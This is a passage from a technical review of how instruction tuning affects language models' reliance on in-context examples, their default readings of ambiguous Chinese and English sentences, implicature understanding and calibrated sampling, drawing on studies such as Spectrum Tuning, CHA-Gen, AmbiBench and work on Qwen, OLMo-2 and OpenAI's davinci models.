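Most of the drops in accuracy on these tasks are about three points or less, and accuracy rises in six of the fifteen cells. The damage is much clearer in the loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct output. On the values survey, the average loss rose after tuning from 1.50 to 4.10 for Gemma and from 1.74 to 4.35 for Qwen, but only from 1.57 to 1.76 for Llama. With natural logarithms, Gemma's figures correspond to a typical probability of about 22% for the person's actual answer before tuning and less than 2% after it.

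The tuned Gemma and Qwen models often choose answers as well or nearly as well as their base models, but they put far too little probability on the answers they don't choose. In all ten comparisons, their confidence matched their accuracy less closely than the base models' did. The tuned Llama's confidence matched its accuracy more closely than its base model's did in four of five comparisons, so this side effect evidently depends on how the developer tunes the model.

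These tasks are a milder test than flipped labels. A person's survey answers may differ from the average without reversing the meaning of anything, so the results can't show directly that the tuned models keep using a default reading. They do show that tuning can weaken the use of examples in current kinds of models, at least those with up to 14 billion parameters. Sorensen and colleagues expect the result to hold for larger models but did not test any.

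### A remedy that starts from the base model

The researchers' remedy, Spectrum Tuning, trains a model on the same kind of prompt. Each training sequence contains a task description followed by many inputs and outputs in random order, and the model learns to predict only the outputs. For the first output it has only the description, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything that fits. For each later output it can also use the earlier ones. A fifth of the sequences omit the description, so the model has to rely on the examples alone.

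Sorensen and colleagues trained models on 38,800 sequences and tested them on tasks from separate sources. On the multiple-choice tasks, the new models had a lower loss than the base models in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. Their accuracy was about the same in ten, better in three and worse in two. On free-text tasks, they mostly matched the base models.

By default, the method trains a base model in place of instruction tuning. The researchers also tried starting from instruction-tuned models. The table gives averages over the test tasks, scaled so that the default version equals 1.

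| Model | Multiple-choice loss (lower is better) | Multiple-choice accuracy | Free-text loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum Tuning from a base model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Base model | 1.19 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 2.62 | 0.98 | 1.30 |
| Spectrum Tuning from an instruction-tuned model | 1.08 | 1.02 | 1.05 |

Most of the lost steerability is therefore recoverable even after instruction tuning, but the result may not satisfy a user who also wants a helpful assistant. On IFEval, a test of how well models follow explicit instructions, the default version of Gemma scored 41%, close to the base model's 44% and far below the instruction-tuned model's 81%.

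Sorensen and colleagues offer three explanations for the damage but test none of them. Instruction tuning may create very strong priors that are hard to override with examples. It may train models too hard on tasks with a single correct answer. Or the models may be overfitted to particular benchmarks, having adapted to well-known tests at the expense of other tasks.

In a side experiment, the researchers trained one version of the model on ordinary capability questions and another on an equal amount of Spectrum Suite data, using the same format with many examples. The two scored almost the same on steerability, so training on questions with one right answer doesn't seem to harm steerability in itself, at least in this format. But the training used only 3,900 sequences, far less than a developer's full instruction tuning, and heavier training on such questions could still harm it.

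### Why AmbiBench seemed to show the opposite

On AmbiBench, text-davinci-002 learned from examples better than the base models and better than people. Flan-PaLM, Gemma and Qwen make it look as if tuning has the opposite effect. The odds formula suggests how both results could hold. With no instruction in the prompt, it reduces to

$$\log\text{odds}=\log\text{prior odds}+b\,E,$$

where $E$ is the evidence from the examples and $b$ the weight that the model gives them. On AmbiBench, a preference for either feature cancelled out on average, so the score depended mostly on $b$. Flipped labels set the same evidence against a large prior. A model with a high $b$ and an even higher prior would do well on AmbiBench and badly on flipped labels.

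Suppose that each disambiguating example multiplies the odds by two in a base model and by four in a tuned one. Suppose also that the prior odds against reversed labels are 10 to 1 in the base model and 10,000 to 1 in the tuned one. The table shows the probability that each model gives to the task that fits the examples. (The numbers are invented.)

| Disambiguating examples | No default: base | No default: tuned | Against the default: base | Against the default: tuned |
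|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 9% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 80% | 94% | 29% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 94% | 99.6% | 62% | 2.5% |
| 6 | 98% | over 99.9% | 86% | 29% |
| 8 | 99.6% | over 99.9% | 96% | 87% |

The tuned model learns faster when there is no default, but it seems much less likely to follow examples that contradict a default. The two small models that did well with arbitrary labels and badly with flipped ones, text-curie-001 and the Flan-PaLM trained on integers, fit this pattern. The number game results fit it too, since accuracy rose with tuning in all three models. In that task, people see a few numbers that obey a hidden rule and judge whether other numbers obey it, and the model has to predict one person's judgements. Of the five tasks in the table, it is probably the most similar to AmbiBench.

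Taken literally, though, the simple formula can't explain Flan-PaLM. If each of 32 flipped examples multiplied the odds by four, the prior odds would have to exceed $10^{19}$ to 1 for the model to keep using the ordinary meaning. It is more believable that each further example adds less evidence. With $\alpha$ at one half, prior odds of about 2,500 to 1 would be enough. Flan-PaLM may also give contrary examples less weight because they look like mistakes, or may assign very little probability to someone having reversed the labels on purpose.

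Another, simpler explanation is that the studies tested differently tuned models. Text-davinci-002 did well on AmbiBench and also followed flipped labels. Flan-T5, which was tuned similarly to Flan-PaLM, did poorly on AmbiBench. If so, OpenAI's training (or its better base model) preserved the use of examples, Google's training damaged it, and the studies' findings don't conflict.

These studies measured accuracy and loss, but the explanation in terms of priors and weights is an inference. None of them estimated priors or weights in a matched pair, or tested one matched pair on both AmbiBench's prompts and flipped labels. Such a test would help distinguish a strong prior from a difference in training.

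## What happens when a sentence itself has two readings?

A user who asks for a translation has named the task, but the text may still be ambiguous. The Chinese phrase 保护主人的猫 contains the words for "protect", "owner" and "cat", with the particle *de* (的) before "cat". This particle links a description to the noun after it. If the description is only "owner", the phrase means "protect the owner's cat". If the description is "protect owner", the phrase means "the cat that protects its owner". No equally short English phrase keeps both meanings, so a translator has to pick one.

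*Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used such phrases to compare five base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Unlike flipped labels, which set a model's default against contrary evidence in the prompt, these phrases come with no evidence for either reading, so the translations show the default alone.

### Fifty translations of each sentence

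The study's dataset, CHA-Gen, has 5,712 short sentences and phrases, of which 2,414 are ambiguous. It is based on a linguistic theory that lists 18 Chinese patterns which become ambiguous when certain words fill them. English has such patterns too. For example, "saw the child with a telescope" has two readings, while "saw the child with a bag" has only one. Language models wrote most of the candidate sentences. A parser and another language model filtered them, and two people reviewed those that the filtering model had labelled ambiguous.

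For the translation test, Mo and colleagues paired each ambiguous sentence with a similar-looking clear one. There were 856 clear sentences, some of them used in several pairs. Each model translated every sentence 50 times, with random sampling, and the researchers grouped the translations by meaning. To do this at scale, they used GPT-4.1 to label 200,000 pairs of translations as same or different in meaning, then trained a smaller model on those labels.

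They then calculated the semantic entropy, which measures how widely the translations spread over different meanings:

$$\text{Ent}(T)=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i.$$

$T$ is the set of 50 translations, and $p_i$ is the share of those translations in group $i$. If all 50 mean the same thing, the entropy is zero, however much the wording varies. If 25 have one meaning and 25 another, the entropy is $\log 2$, or 0.69 with natural logarithms. A split of 45 to 5 gives $0.9\times0.105+0.1\times2.303$, or about 0.33.

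Tuning lowered the average entropy of Qwen2.5-7B from 1.53 to 0.42, which is equivalent to going from 4.6 equally common meanings to 1.5. Entropy fell by 69% to 77% in all five pairs of base and tuned models, which came from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families and had 7 to 32 billion parameters.

A phrase with two readings can't score above 0.69 if every translation is correct. Much of the base models' variety must therefore come from something other than the ambiguity, such as mistranslations or translations that the grouping wrongly separated. An automatic quality score supports this conclusion. The tuned model's translations scored higher on average in every pair, although the base model's best of 50 scored higher than the tuned model's.

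### Sibling models with opposite defaults

Mo and colleagues published how often translations took each reading for a few phrases. Each cell below gives the percentage of translations with the first reading and the percentage with the second, before and after tuning. The remaining translations had another meaning or were too poor to count.

| First reading / second reading | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
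|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cat that protects its owner / protect the owner's cat | 40/42 → 100/0 | 4/86 → 0/100 | 36/46 → 100/0 | 4/86 → 0/100 |
| A fully sealed package / all the sealed packages | 18/60 → 0/76 | 52/38 → 100/0 | 62/26 → 100/0 | 24/70 → 96/4 |
| Someone helped the old man / the old man helped | 36/12 → 22/74 | 68/14 → 100/0 | 34/46 → 0/100 | 22/62 → 0/100 |

Before tuning, Qwen3-8B split fairly evenly between the two readings of the cat phrase. After tuning, all 50 of its translations were about a cat that protects its owner, while all 50 from the tuned Qwen3-14B were about protecting the owner's cat. The two models come from the same developer and generation, yet a user of either one could sample 50 translations without learning that the phrase has another reading.

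One might expect tuning simply to exaggerate whatever the base model already preferred. In eight of the twelve cells, the reading that was ahead before tuning stayed ahead. Two of the exceptions are the near-even splits on the cat phrase, where the base model's slight lean could be chance. The other two are harder to dismiss. Qwen3-14B went from 70% "all the sealed packages" to 96% "a fully sealed package", and Qwen2.5-7B changed its mind about who helped whom. So tuning can apparently replace a default as well as strengthen one. (The tuned models also received the request in their chat format, which may account for some of the change. And these are hand-picked phrases, so they can't show how often such reversals happen.)

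Whether a fixed default helps depends on how often users mean that reading. Suppose 80% of the people who enter a phrase mean reading A. A model that always chooses A is right 80% of the time, and one that always chooses B is right 20% of the time. A model that chooses A 80% of the time and B the rest, regardless of what the user meant, is right 68% of the time ($0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2$). If users are evenly divided, all three are right half the time. Tuning therefore makes it more important to pick the right default, unless the developer trains the model to offer both readings. Mo and colleagues don't report which reading Chinese speakers prefer for the cat phrase, so we can't tell which sibling model has the better default.

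Base models also have strong defaults. One sentence in the study could mean either that someone protects the weak or that the weak do the protecting. At least 92% of the translations from each of the four base models had the first meaning, and none had the second. Mo and colleagues point out that people write about protecting the weak far more often than about protection by the weak. A model can learn this default from ordinary text, without instruction tuning.

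### Does tuning make a model less sensitive to ambiguity?

Mo and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning makes models overconfident and that base models capture the range of meanings better. Part of their evidence is that tuning shrinks the gap in entropy between ambiguous and clear sentences. The gap does shrink in every pair, but entropy also falls overall, so the ratio of entropy between the two kinds of sentence is a useful check. It is calculated here from the published averages.

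| Pair | Base: ambiguous, clear | Tuned: ambiguous, clear | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.606, 1.307 | 0.440, 0.380 | 0.30 → 0.06 | 1.23 → 1.16 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.547, 1.299 | 0.361, 0.295 | 0.25 → 0.07 | 1.19 → 1.23 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.227, 0.991 | 0.313, 0.248 | 0.24 → 0.07 | 1.24 → 1.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.318, 1.071 | 0.414, 0.311 | 0.25 → 0.10 | 1.23 → 1.33 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.198, 0.983 | 0.310, 0.242 | 0.21 → 0.07 | 1.22 → 1.28 |

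The ratio rises in four of the five pairs, and in all five on CHAmbi, an older set of longer Chinese sentences collected mostly from the internet. A tuned model's translations usually vary slightly more on ambiguous sentences than its base model's do, relative to each model's usual variation. The base models have high entropy, around 1 or above, even on clear sentences, which hardly suggests that they notice ambiguity well.

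The gap and the ratio measure different things, though. Total entropy is the entropy of the choice between readings plus the average entropy within each reading. If mistakes and stray translations are about equally varied for both kinds of sentence, subtracting the clear sentences' entropy from the ambiguous sentences' entropy leaves the part due to the choice of reading. For Qwen3-8B, that part falls after tuning from 0.25, equivalent to a split of about 93 to 7 between two readings, to 0.10, or about 98 to 2. By this measure, Mo and colleagues are right that the tuned model's output preserves less of the ambiguity.

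The tuned model may still distinguish ambiguous sentences from clear ones as well as the base model does. That depends on how much the scores for the two kinds of sentence overlap, which averages don't show. The study's closest measure of this is the share of pairs in which the ambiguous sentence has the higher entropy. Base models generally do better on this measure, which favours the study's claim. But when all 50 of a model's translations of each sentence are equivalent, both entropies are zero, and the tie counts against the model. Tuned models must produce many more such ties, since their average entropy on CHAmbi is below 0.21. Leaving out the ties, or counting each as half a point, would make the comparison fairer.

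There is therefore good evidence that instruction tuning strengthens a model's default reading, but only weak evidence that it makes the model less able to detect both readings. A tuned model could detect both readings of the cat phrase and still always produce the same one.

### Asking about the ambiguity directly

An alternative is to ask the model whether a sentence is ambiguous. Mo and colleagues asked twelve tuned models this yes-or-no question about every sentence in CHA-Gen. Only two scored above 58%, which a model would get by always answering no. Many gave the same answer for nearly every sentence.

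Letting the model reason first made its answers more balanced, but it also revealed a different problem. Qwen3-32B correctly identified that a phrase could mean either "all the damaged machinery" or "the completely damaged machinery", but then wrongly labeled it unambiguous because it judged that Chinese speakers would more likely mean the first.

There is some evidence that tuned models hold information about ambiguity that they don't use in their answers. *Trick or Neat* (Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) tested four instruction-tuned models of about 7 billion parameters on variations of sentences such as "The man saw the woman with the telescope". The models were poor at saying which were ambiguous, but a simple classifier trained on the internal activations of Llama 3 or Gemma could tell with about 90% accuracy. However, the classifier saw only 142 variations of that one sentence.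 The ambiguous versions mention things like binoculars and the clear ones mention things like books, so it may have learned to recognise optical instruments rather than ambiguity. The study also didn't test base models, so it can't show whether tuning is what keeps the information out of the answers.

An older benchmark, AmbiEnt, does include both kinds of model. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a set of 1,645 pairs of English sentences, about a third of them ambiguous, built by linguistics students and the researchers. The question for each pair is whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. "John and Anna are married" contradicts "John and Anna are not a couple" if they are married to each other, but not if each has a different spouse.

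Liu and colleagues ran three tests on davinci and text-davinci-003. In one, the models had to rewrite an ambiguous sentence once for each meaning. Out of 50 examples, raters accepted one of davinci's attempts (2%) and two of text-davinci-003's (4%). In another, a true-or-false test on what a sentence may, must or cannot mean, davinci scored 57.8% and text-davinci-003 scored 49.6%, where guessing would give 50%.

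The last test is the closest to the Chinese study. The researchers generated 100 continuations of each unambiguous rewrite and measured how much less likely they were under the model after the original, ambiguous sentence. If a model keeps both meanings open, the continuations of either should still be fairly likely. For comparison, the researchers also tested continuations of a sentence with a false meaning, made by swapping one noun, such as "library" for "school". Davinci ranked both true meanings above the false one for 75.7% of the sentences and text-davinci-003 for 71.4%. With roughly 500 sentences, a difference of four points could be chance. The tuned Flan-T5 scored highest, at 81%, although it did worst at writing out the meanings.

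Neither kind of model does consistently better on AmbiEnt, and the two GPT models tested on it are not a matched pair. The results do show why a model's own statements about ambiguity are a poor guide. For 76% of the pairs of meanings, GPT-4 agreed that the sentence might mean either one, but also that it could *only* mean the first and that it could *only* mean the second. Liu and colleagues suspected that larger models might increasingly favour common interpretations over rare ones, and Mo and colleagues later reported a similar effect from tuning.

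### Attachment and scope in English

Much of the work on English is about attachment (which part of a sentence a phrase describes) and scope (how much of the sentence a word like "every" applies to). "Which dishes does every restaurant serve?" could be a request for a separate menu for each restaurant (the distributive reading) or for the dishes that all the restaurants serve.

*AMBROSIA* (2024), a benchmark in which models turn ambiguous questions into database queries, found that the instruction-tuned Llama 3-70B strongly favored certain readings. Among ambiguous questions for which the model wrote at least one correct query, it chose the distributive reading in 80% of cases. When a phrase could attach to a smaller or larger part of the sentence, the model chose the larger part in more than 97% of cases. It would thus read "writers and editors on short contracts" as meaning that both groups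 are on short contracts.

The analysis covers only a tuned model, so it can't show whether instruction tuning caused these figures. *Zero and Few-shot Semantic Parsing with Ambiguous Inputs* (2023) had found a similar pattern in an earlier group of models, which tended to produce one reading of a sentence and never the other.

A one-sided default can also match what people do. *Scope Ambiguities in Large Language Models* (Kamath, Schuster and colleagues, 2024) reports that several models identified the reading people prefer in scope-ambiguous sentences, in some cases more than 90% of the time. Reading-time studies cited by Karamolegkou and colleagues suggest that people also tend to start with one attachment, taking "with the telescope" to describe how the man saw the woman. If most speakers mean the preferred reading, an even split would be a worse result. Mo and colleagues gave the same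 Chinese sentences to a base model and its tuned version, but that comparison is missing for scope and attachment in English.

### Implied meaning

People often mean something other than what their words literally state. Someone who answers "Can you come to my party on Friday?" with "I have to work" is declining. Linguists call this implied meaning an implicature. Most listeners agree on what the speaker meant, so a model's interpretation can be right or wrong, unlike with the cat phrase.

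Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, tested models on 600 exchanges of this kind, each with an implied yes or no. They added "which means yes" or "which means no" to the end of each exchange and checked which version had the higher probability under the model. For ChatGPT and GPT-4, whose probabilities were not available, they used the written answer instead. They ran every test with six wordings of the prompt, and the table gives the average accuracy. Guessing would score 50%, and people averaged 86.2%.

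| Model | Training | No examples | One example | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci) | base | 57.7 | 65.7 | 68.7 |
| text-davinci-002 | tuned | 70.6 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Cohere, 52 billion | base | 58.5 | 63.0 | 65.1 |
| Cohere-command, 52 billion | tuned from the model above | 60.2 | 72.8 | 75.4 |
| T0, 11 billion | tuned | 55.6 | 47.8 | 47.0 |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | tuned | 60.8 | 57.4 | 61.7 |
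| GPT-4 | tuned | 81.8 | 82.3 | 82.0 |

The Cohere models matter most because they form a matched pair. With no examples they are almost level, but with five the tuned model, Cohere-command, leads by about ten points. Ruis and colleagues think it mainly learns from the examples what kind of answer to give. They checked this by giving the examples random labels, and its accuracy did not drop. Knowing the format was evidently not enough for the base model. In the FLAN translation test, five examples brought a base model level with a tuned one. They don't here, which suggests that tuning improved how the model interprets the sentence and not only how well it recognizes the task.

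T0 and Flan-T5 gained little or nothing over the base models in the study. Ruis and colleagues attribute this to the kind of instructions in the training data. Those two models learned from reused templates, while Cohere-command and OpenAI's models learned from data in which each example had its own instruction. More varied instructions might well help a model work out what people mean, but this is a hypothesis, because OpenAI and Cohere did not publish their full methods and the two groups of models differ in other ways. Size is probably not the whole explanation, since OpenAI's smaller text-curie-001 scored 69% with no examples in the prompt.

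Even good models had trouble when the literal meaning suggested the wrong answer. In one exchange, someone asks whether there is a bus to the station and is told "You can't rely on it", which implies that there is one. With five examples in the prompt, GPT-4 got this wrong in all six wordings, but it got five right when the examples included written-out reasoning. Adding this reasoning raised its overall score to 86.5%, the same as the average person's.

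The base models in the study are now old, and newer ones do much better. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, repeated the test without examples. The base version of OLMo-2 scored 71.7% with 7 billion parameters and 75.5% with 32 billion, both above text-davinci-002's 70.6%. Even the base Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters reached 63.8%, ahead of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Better pretraining can therefore account for a good part of what looked like an effect of instruction tuning in 2022. The exchanges had been public since 2020, though, so some of the newer models may have been trained on them. Yu and colleagues ran this test only on base models, so it doesn't show how much tuning would still add.

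Their main experiment does compare six sets of base and tuned versions, but on a different task. Each of its 1,300 items has two replies to the same remark. For example, when asked "Are you going to the gym?", one colleague says "Yes, I've been slacking off lately and need to catch up", and the other says "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The model has to explain what the speaker means by one reply and why someone might prefer it to the other. GPT-4.1 then judged which of two models' explanations was better.

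The fully tuned versions beat their base models in 80% to 90% of comparisons. They were trained first to imitate good responses and then with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses so that the preferred one becomes more probable. After imitation training alone, five of the six models beat their base versions, but the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 lost to its base model, winning only 43% of the time.

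These win rates probably overstate how much tuning improves the understanding of implied meaning. Tuned models are trained to write clear explanatory paragraphs, and a judge may reward the writing along with the insight. Human raters agreed fairly well with GPT-4.1 on a sample, but the writing could have swayed them too. The yes-or-no test avoids this problem because the model doesn't have to write anything. On that test, the best evidence that tuning helps is still the ten-point gap between the two Cohere models.

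## What in the training produces the difference?

Cohere made Cohere-command directly from its 52-billion-parameter base model, so the ten-point gap between the two on implied meaning must come from the tuning. Most of the evidence on task choice comes from davinci and text-davinci-002, whose differences can't be attributed to tuning alone because their pretraining data also differed. Their sizes may have differed too, since OpenAI never released a parameter count for text-davinci-002.

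### Which model came from which

The model text-davinci-002 was not the InstructGPT of Ouyang and colleagues' paper, which learned by reinforcement learning against a reward model, though many researchers thought it was. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, corrects its writer's earlier claim that reinforcement learning caused text-davinci-002 to fall into the same few outputs. The writer had discussed the idea with dozens of people for months before learning of the mistake. The only public clue was a side note in the InstructGPT announcement, where OpenAI said that the models available to customers were trained by a "similar but slightly different" method.

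OpenAI then described the method in its *Model index for researchers*, a web page it has since taken down. The family tree below combines the index with OpenAI's other statements about these models.

| Model | Starting point | Later training |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | GPT-3 | None |
| InstructGPT, as in the 2022 paper | GPT-3 | Demonstrations, then reinforcement learning |
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 | Demonstrations and top-rated outputs |
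| code-davinci-002 | Newer pretraining on prose and code | None |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | Demonstrations and top-rated outputs |
| text-davinci-003 | An improved text-davinci-002 | Demonstrations, then reinforcement learning |

OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with a method it called FeedME. The model learned to imitate human-written responses, along with other models' outputs that labellers had scored 7 out of 7 for quality. This is supervised training, because the model copies fixed texts and no reward model scores its own attempts. Human ratings still matter, because they determine which model outputs it copies.

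The difference explains why two versions of the AmbiBench abstract disagree. In the conference version, Tamkin and colleagues credit reinforcement learning, which applies only to text-davinci-003. In the other, they credit "human feedback data", which also applies to text-davinci-002. Since text-davinci-002 also learned from examples better than the human participants did, a model evidently doesn't itself need reinforcement learning to do well on AmbiBench.

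Reinforcement learning may still have played an indirect part. Jan Leike said the top-rated outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with "probably very few samples from base models if any". If some of those models had gone through reinforcement learning, text-davinci-002 could have learned their behavior by imitation. A commenter under *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* makes this point, and OpenAI has published nothing that confirms it or rules it out.

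Si and colleagues' comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning, because text-davinci-002 was tuned from a newer base model, code-davinci-002, rather than from davinci. When the choice was between entailment and genre, davinci followed entailment 12% of the time and text-davinci-002 71%. Tuning added only 11 points if code-davinci-002 would have scored 60%, but all 59 if it would have scored 12%. Code-davinci-002's good performance on the HANS pairs doesn't show how much tuning added, because being able to judge entailment is different from choosing it without being told to.

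Running code-davinci-002 on the same prompts would have isolated the effect of tuning on the newer base, and running text-davinci-001 would have shown what roughly the same tuning did to the older base.

### The original models are no longer available

Nobody outside OpenAI can run those tests now. OpenAI announced in July 2023, in *GPT-4 API general availability*, that it would withdraw its older models. Its *Deprecations* page lists 4 January 2024 as the shutdown date for davinci, code-davinci-002 and all three text-davinci models. Microsoft sold access to some of the same models through Azure, and its *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models* gives 14 June 2024 as the cutoff for customers with existing deployments.

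On the same day in January, OpenAI stopped letting customers fine-tune davinci and cut off access to the models they had already fine-tuned. Those almost certainly include the ones Tamkin and colleagues trained on ambiguous examples. OpenAI replaced davinci with a newer base model, davinci-002 (a different model from text-davinci-002), and later scheduled davinci-002 to be shut down on 28 September 2026.

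The published scores, prompts and code are still available, but researchers have to use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and keep, to find out what tuning itself does.

### Adding the tuning a little at a time

Matched pairs have already shown that tuning alone can change a default. Flan-PaLM held on to the ordinary meaning of labels more than PaLM did, and tuned Qwen models gave far less varied translations than their base versions. But a pair only shows the two ends of the process. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, looked at what happens in between. (This is not the Jang who led the study of altered puzzles.)

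They gave models a simple job that calls for variety. A prompt states some probabilities, such as A with 70% and B with 30%, and asks for one draw. After 200 calls, about 140 answers should be A. The researchers measured how far the answers were from the target with the total-variation distance,

$$TV(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|,$$

where $P(x)$ is the share of answers that were $x$ and $Q(x)$ is the share the prompt asked for. If all 200 answers are A, the distance is half of $0.3+0.3$, or 0.3. A perfect match gives 0.

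The five targets were a fair coin, the 70/30 split, and three distributions over five options. A model that always gave the most likely option would have an average distance of 0.54 from these targets. The base versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, averaged 0.19 to 0.20. After tuning, Llama averaged 0.34, Mistral 0.45 and Qwen 0.54. On each target, the tuned Qwen model's distance matched that of a model that always gives the most likely option, to two decimal places. Tuning increased the distance in 14 of 15 comparisons. The exception was Llama on the 70/30 split, where the distance fell from 0.15 to 0.02.

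These figures have a weakness. The base models received three solved examples before each question, because they don't reliably follow a bare instruction, while the tuned models received the question alone in their chat format. The researchers therefore ran a second test with the same prompt throughout, changing only the parameters. They subtracted the base model's parameters from the tuned model's, which gives the total change that tuning made, and then added a fraction $\alpha$ of this change back to the base model:

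$$\theta(\alpha)=\theta_{\text{base}}+\alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}}-\theta_{\text{base}}).$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the base model, and $\alpha=1$ gives the released tuned model. Setting $\alpha=1.25$ goes a quarter further in the same direction, which produces a model that nobody trained. The table shows the average distance from the target and the average probability of the model's top answer.

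| Fraction of the tuning added | OLMo-2: distance | OLMo-2: top answer | Qwen2.5: distance | Qwen2.5: top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.236 | 39.5% | 0.198 | 58.8% |
| 0.25 | 0.234 | 40.4% | 0.248 | 60.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.254 | 43.1% | 0.291 | 63.5% |
| 0.75 | 0.274 | 45.6% | 0.379 | 70.2% |
| 1 | 0.317 | 47.7% | 0.459 | 84.9% |
| 1.25 | 0.410 | 55.0% | 0.519 | 94.7% |

(For OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the tuned version here has had only its first stage of tuning, on demonstrations. For Qwen2.5 it is the finished model.)

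This is about as direct as causal evidence gets for a pair of released models. With the prompt fixed, applying more of the tuning update makes the answers more concentrated, and the trend continues past the point where the developers stopped. The chat format also matters. The finished Qwen model scored 0.540 in its chat format and 0.459 in the base model's format, so roughly a quarter of the apparent effect of tuning comes from the change in format. The Chinese translation test had the same mismatch in formats.

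The OLMo-2 results are harder to interpret than Qwen's. A model that matched all five targets perfectly would give its top answer an average probability of 46%. Qwen's average is 84.9%, so it is clearly overconfident. OLMo-2's average at full strength is 47.7%, so it is not overconfident on average. Much of its error must come from favouring the wrong options, or from being overconfident on some targets and underconfident on others.

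### Which stage of tuning does it?

The developers of OLMo-2 released a version of the model after each stage of tuning, so Jang and colleagues could measure the distance at each stage. It rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after training on demonstrations, 0.411 after direct preference optimisation and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The first two stages account for most of the rise, in about equal parts. Because each stage builds on the last, though, we can't tell what effect reinforcement learning would have had if applied directly to the base model.

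Mistral's tuning, as publicly described, involved only supervised training, yet the tuned model's answers were much further from the targets than the base model's. Together with the history of text-davinci-002, this makes it hard to attribute the change to reinforcement learning.

Could any long stretch of further training have the same effect? To check, Jang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder, which Qwen's developers made by continuing to pretrain the same base model on trillions more tokens without instructions. Its average distance was 0.168, slightly better than the original base model's 0.203. This bears on text-davinci-002, whose base also learned from a great deal of code. Code alone probably didn't make that model's answers more concentrated. (Whether it made the model better at entailment is another question, and the experiment has nothing to say on it.)

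A request for a random draw states exactly what the user wants, so it isn't ambiguous, and a model that answers A every time has not done what was asked. The experiment explains why a tuned model settles so firmly on one output, but it can't explain why that output follows entailment instead of genre. The preferred answer can look arbitrary. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o gave 42 in 78% of calls, and when told not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52%. Five tuned models from other families favoured 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1. The sibling Qwen models may have arrived at their opposite readings of the cat phrase in a similarly arbitrary way.

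A model that gives concentrated answers may still retain the alternatives. When the researchers asked for a list of 20 draws in a single reply, the tuned Llama came within 0.10 of every target, and its base model within 0.17. So the tuned model could represent the whole distribution, even though separate calls repeatedly gave the same part of it. This supports the suspicion that a tuned model can detect both readings of an ambiguous phrase and still produce only one.

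The study included no matched pairs above 8 billion parameters and did not test task choice. Someone could easily run the same procedure on Si and colleagues' prompts, adding the tuning a quarter at a time to see whether the model shifts from genre to entailment gradually or suddenly.

### Practice at telling tasks apart

There are four possible explanations for how tuning changes the reading a model chooses. The best tested is that tuned models have practised on ambiguous prompts. OpenAI described text-davinci-002 as trained to follow instructions, which is a different skill from working out a rule from labels. But Tamkin and colleagues point out that some of the InstructGPT training prompts combined an instruction with several solved examples. If some of those instructions were vague, the model would have had to use the examples to work out what was wanted, and might have got better at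 this in general.

To test whether such practice could be enough, Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned davinci on the kind of prompt AmbiBench uses. The benchmark's six tasks form three pairs, and in each of three runs they trained the model on two pairs and tested it on the third. In one run, for instance, the model was trained on the tasks involving animals, places, religious leaders and pronouns, then tested on those involving proper nouns and negation.

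The training set had only 272 prompts, 68 for each task, and each prompt contained between 4 and 20 labelled sentences. With an average of 12 sentences per prompt, davinci was trained on fewer than 3,300 short sentences in total.

That was enough to close the gap with text-davinci-002 in all three repetitions. The fine-tuned davinci seemed to do better over the first eight examples in a prompt, though it still fell short of the Bayesian oracle.

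For comparison, the researchers trained other copies of davinci on the same amount of unambiguous data, in which only one feature varied within a prompt. For example, if the labels depended on the place, the sentences might mention both meadows and museums but only people, never animals. These copies saw the same sort of sentence in the same layouts and practised the same letters, but they didn't improve at all.

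The comparison rules out the explanation that davinci only needed practice with the format. The result also makes sense given what each kind of practice rewards. When only one feature varies, a model can get every label right by tracking what changes from sentence to sentence. When two features vary, it has to compare each of them with the labels, which is what AmbiBench tests.

However, ambiguous training prompts would also reward a model for copying the label of an earlier sentence of the same kind. One could test for this by separately scoring the sentences whose combination of features hasn't yet appeared in the prompt. Suppose a prompt has labelled an animal outdoors X, a person indoors Y and a person outdoors X. The rule must concern the place, so an animal indoors should get a Y. A model that copies would have to guess, because the prompt has no earlier animal indoors.

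Even if davinci did learn to identify the rule, the experiment shows only that practice with ambiguity is sufficient, not that this is what happened at OpenAI. Tamkin and colleagues say only that their result supports the hypothesis. When a labeller writes an instruction and matching examples, the instruction usually makes the task clear, so the prompt probably gives little practice with ambiguity. But natural examples differ in many ways at once (length, topic, wording), so a model may get this practice from almost any prompt that has examples and a vague or missing instruction.

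This account fits the poorly performing tuned models fairly well. T0++ was near chance on AmbiBench at best, and its training prompts contained no solved examples. Flan-T5's training did include solved examples, but with the kind of instructions and meaningful labels that symbol tuning later removed for Flan-PaLM. The content of the tuning data seems to matter more than whether a model has been tuned.

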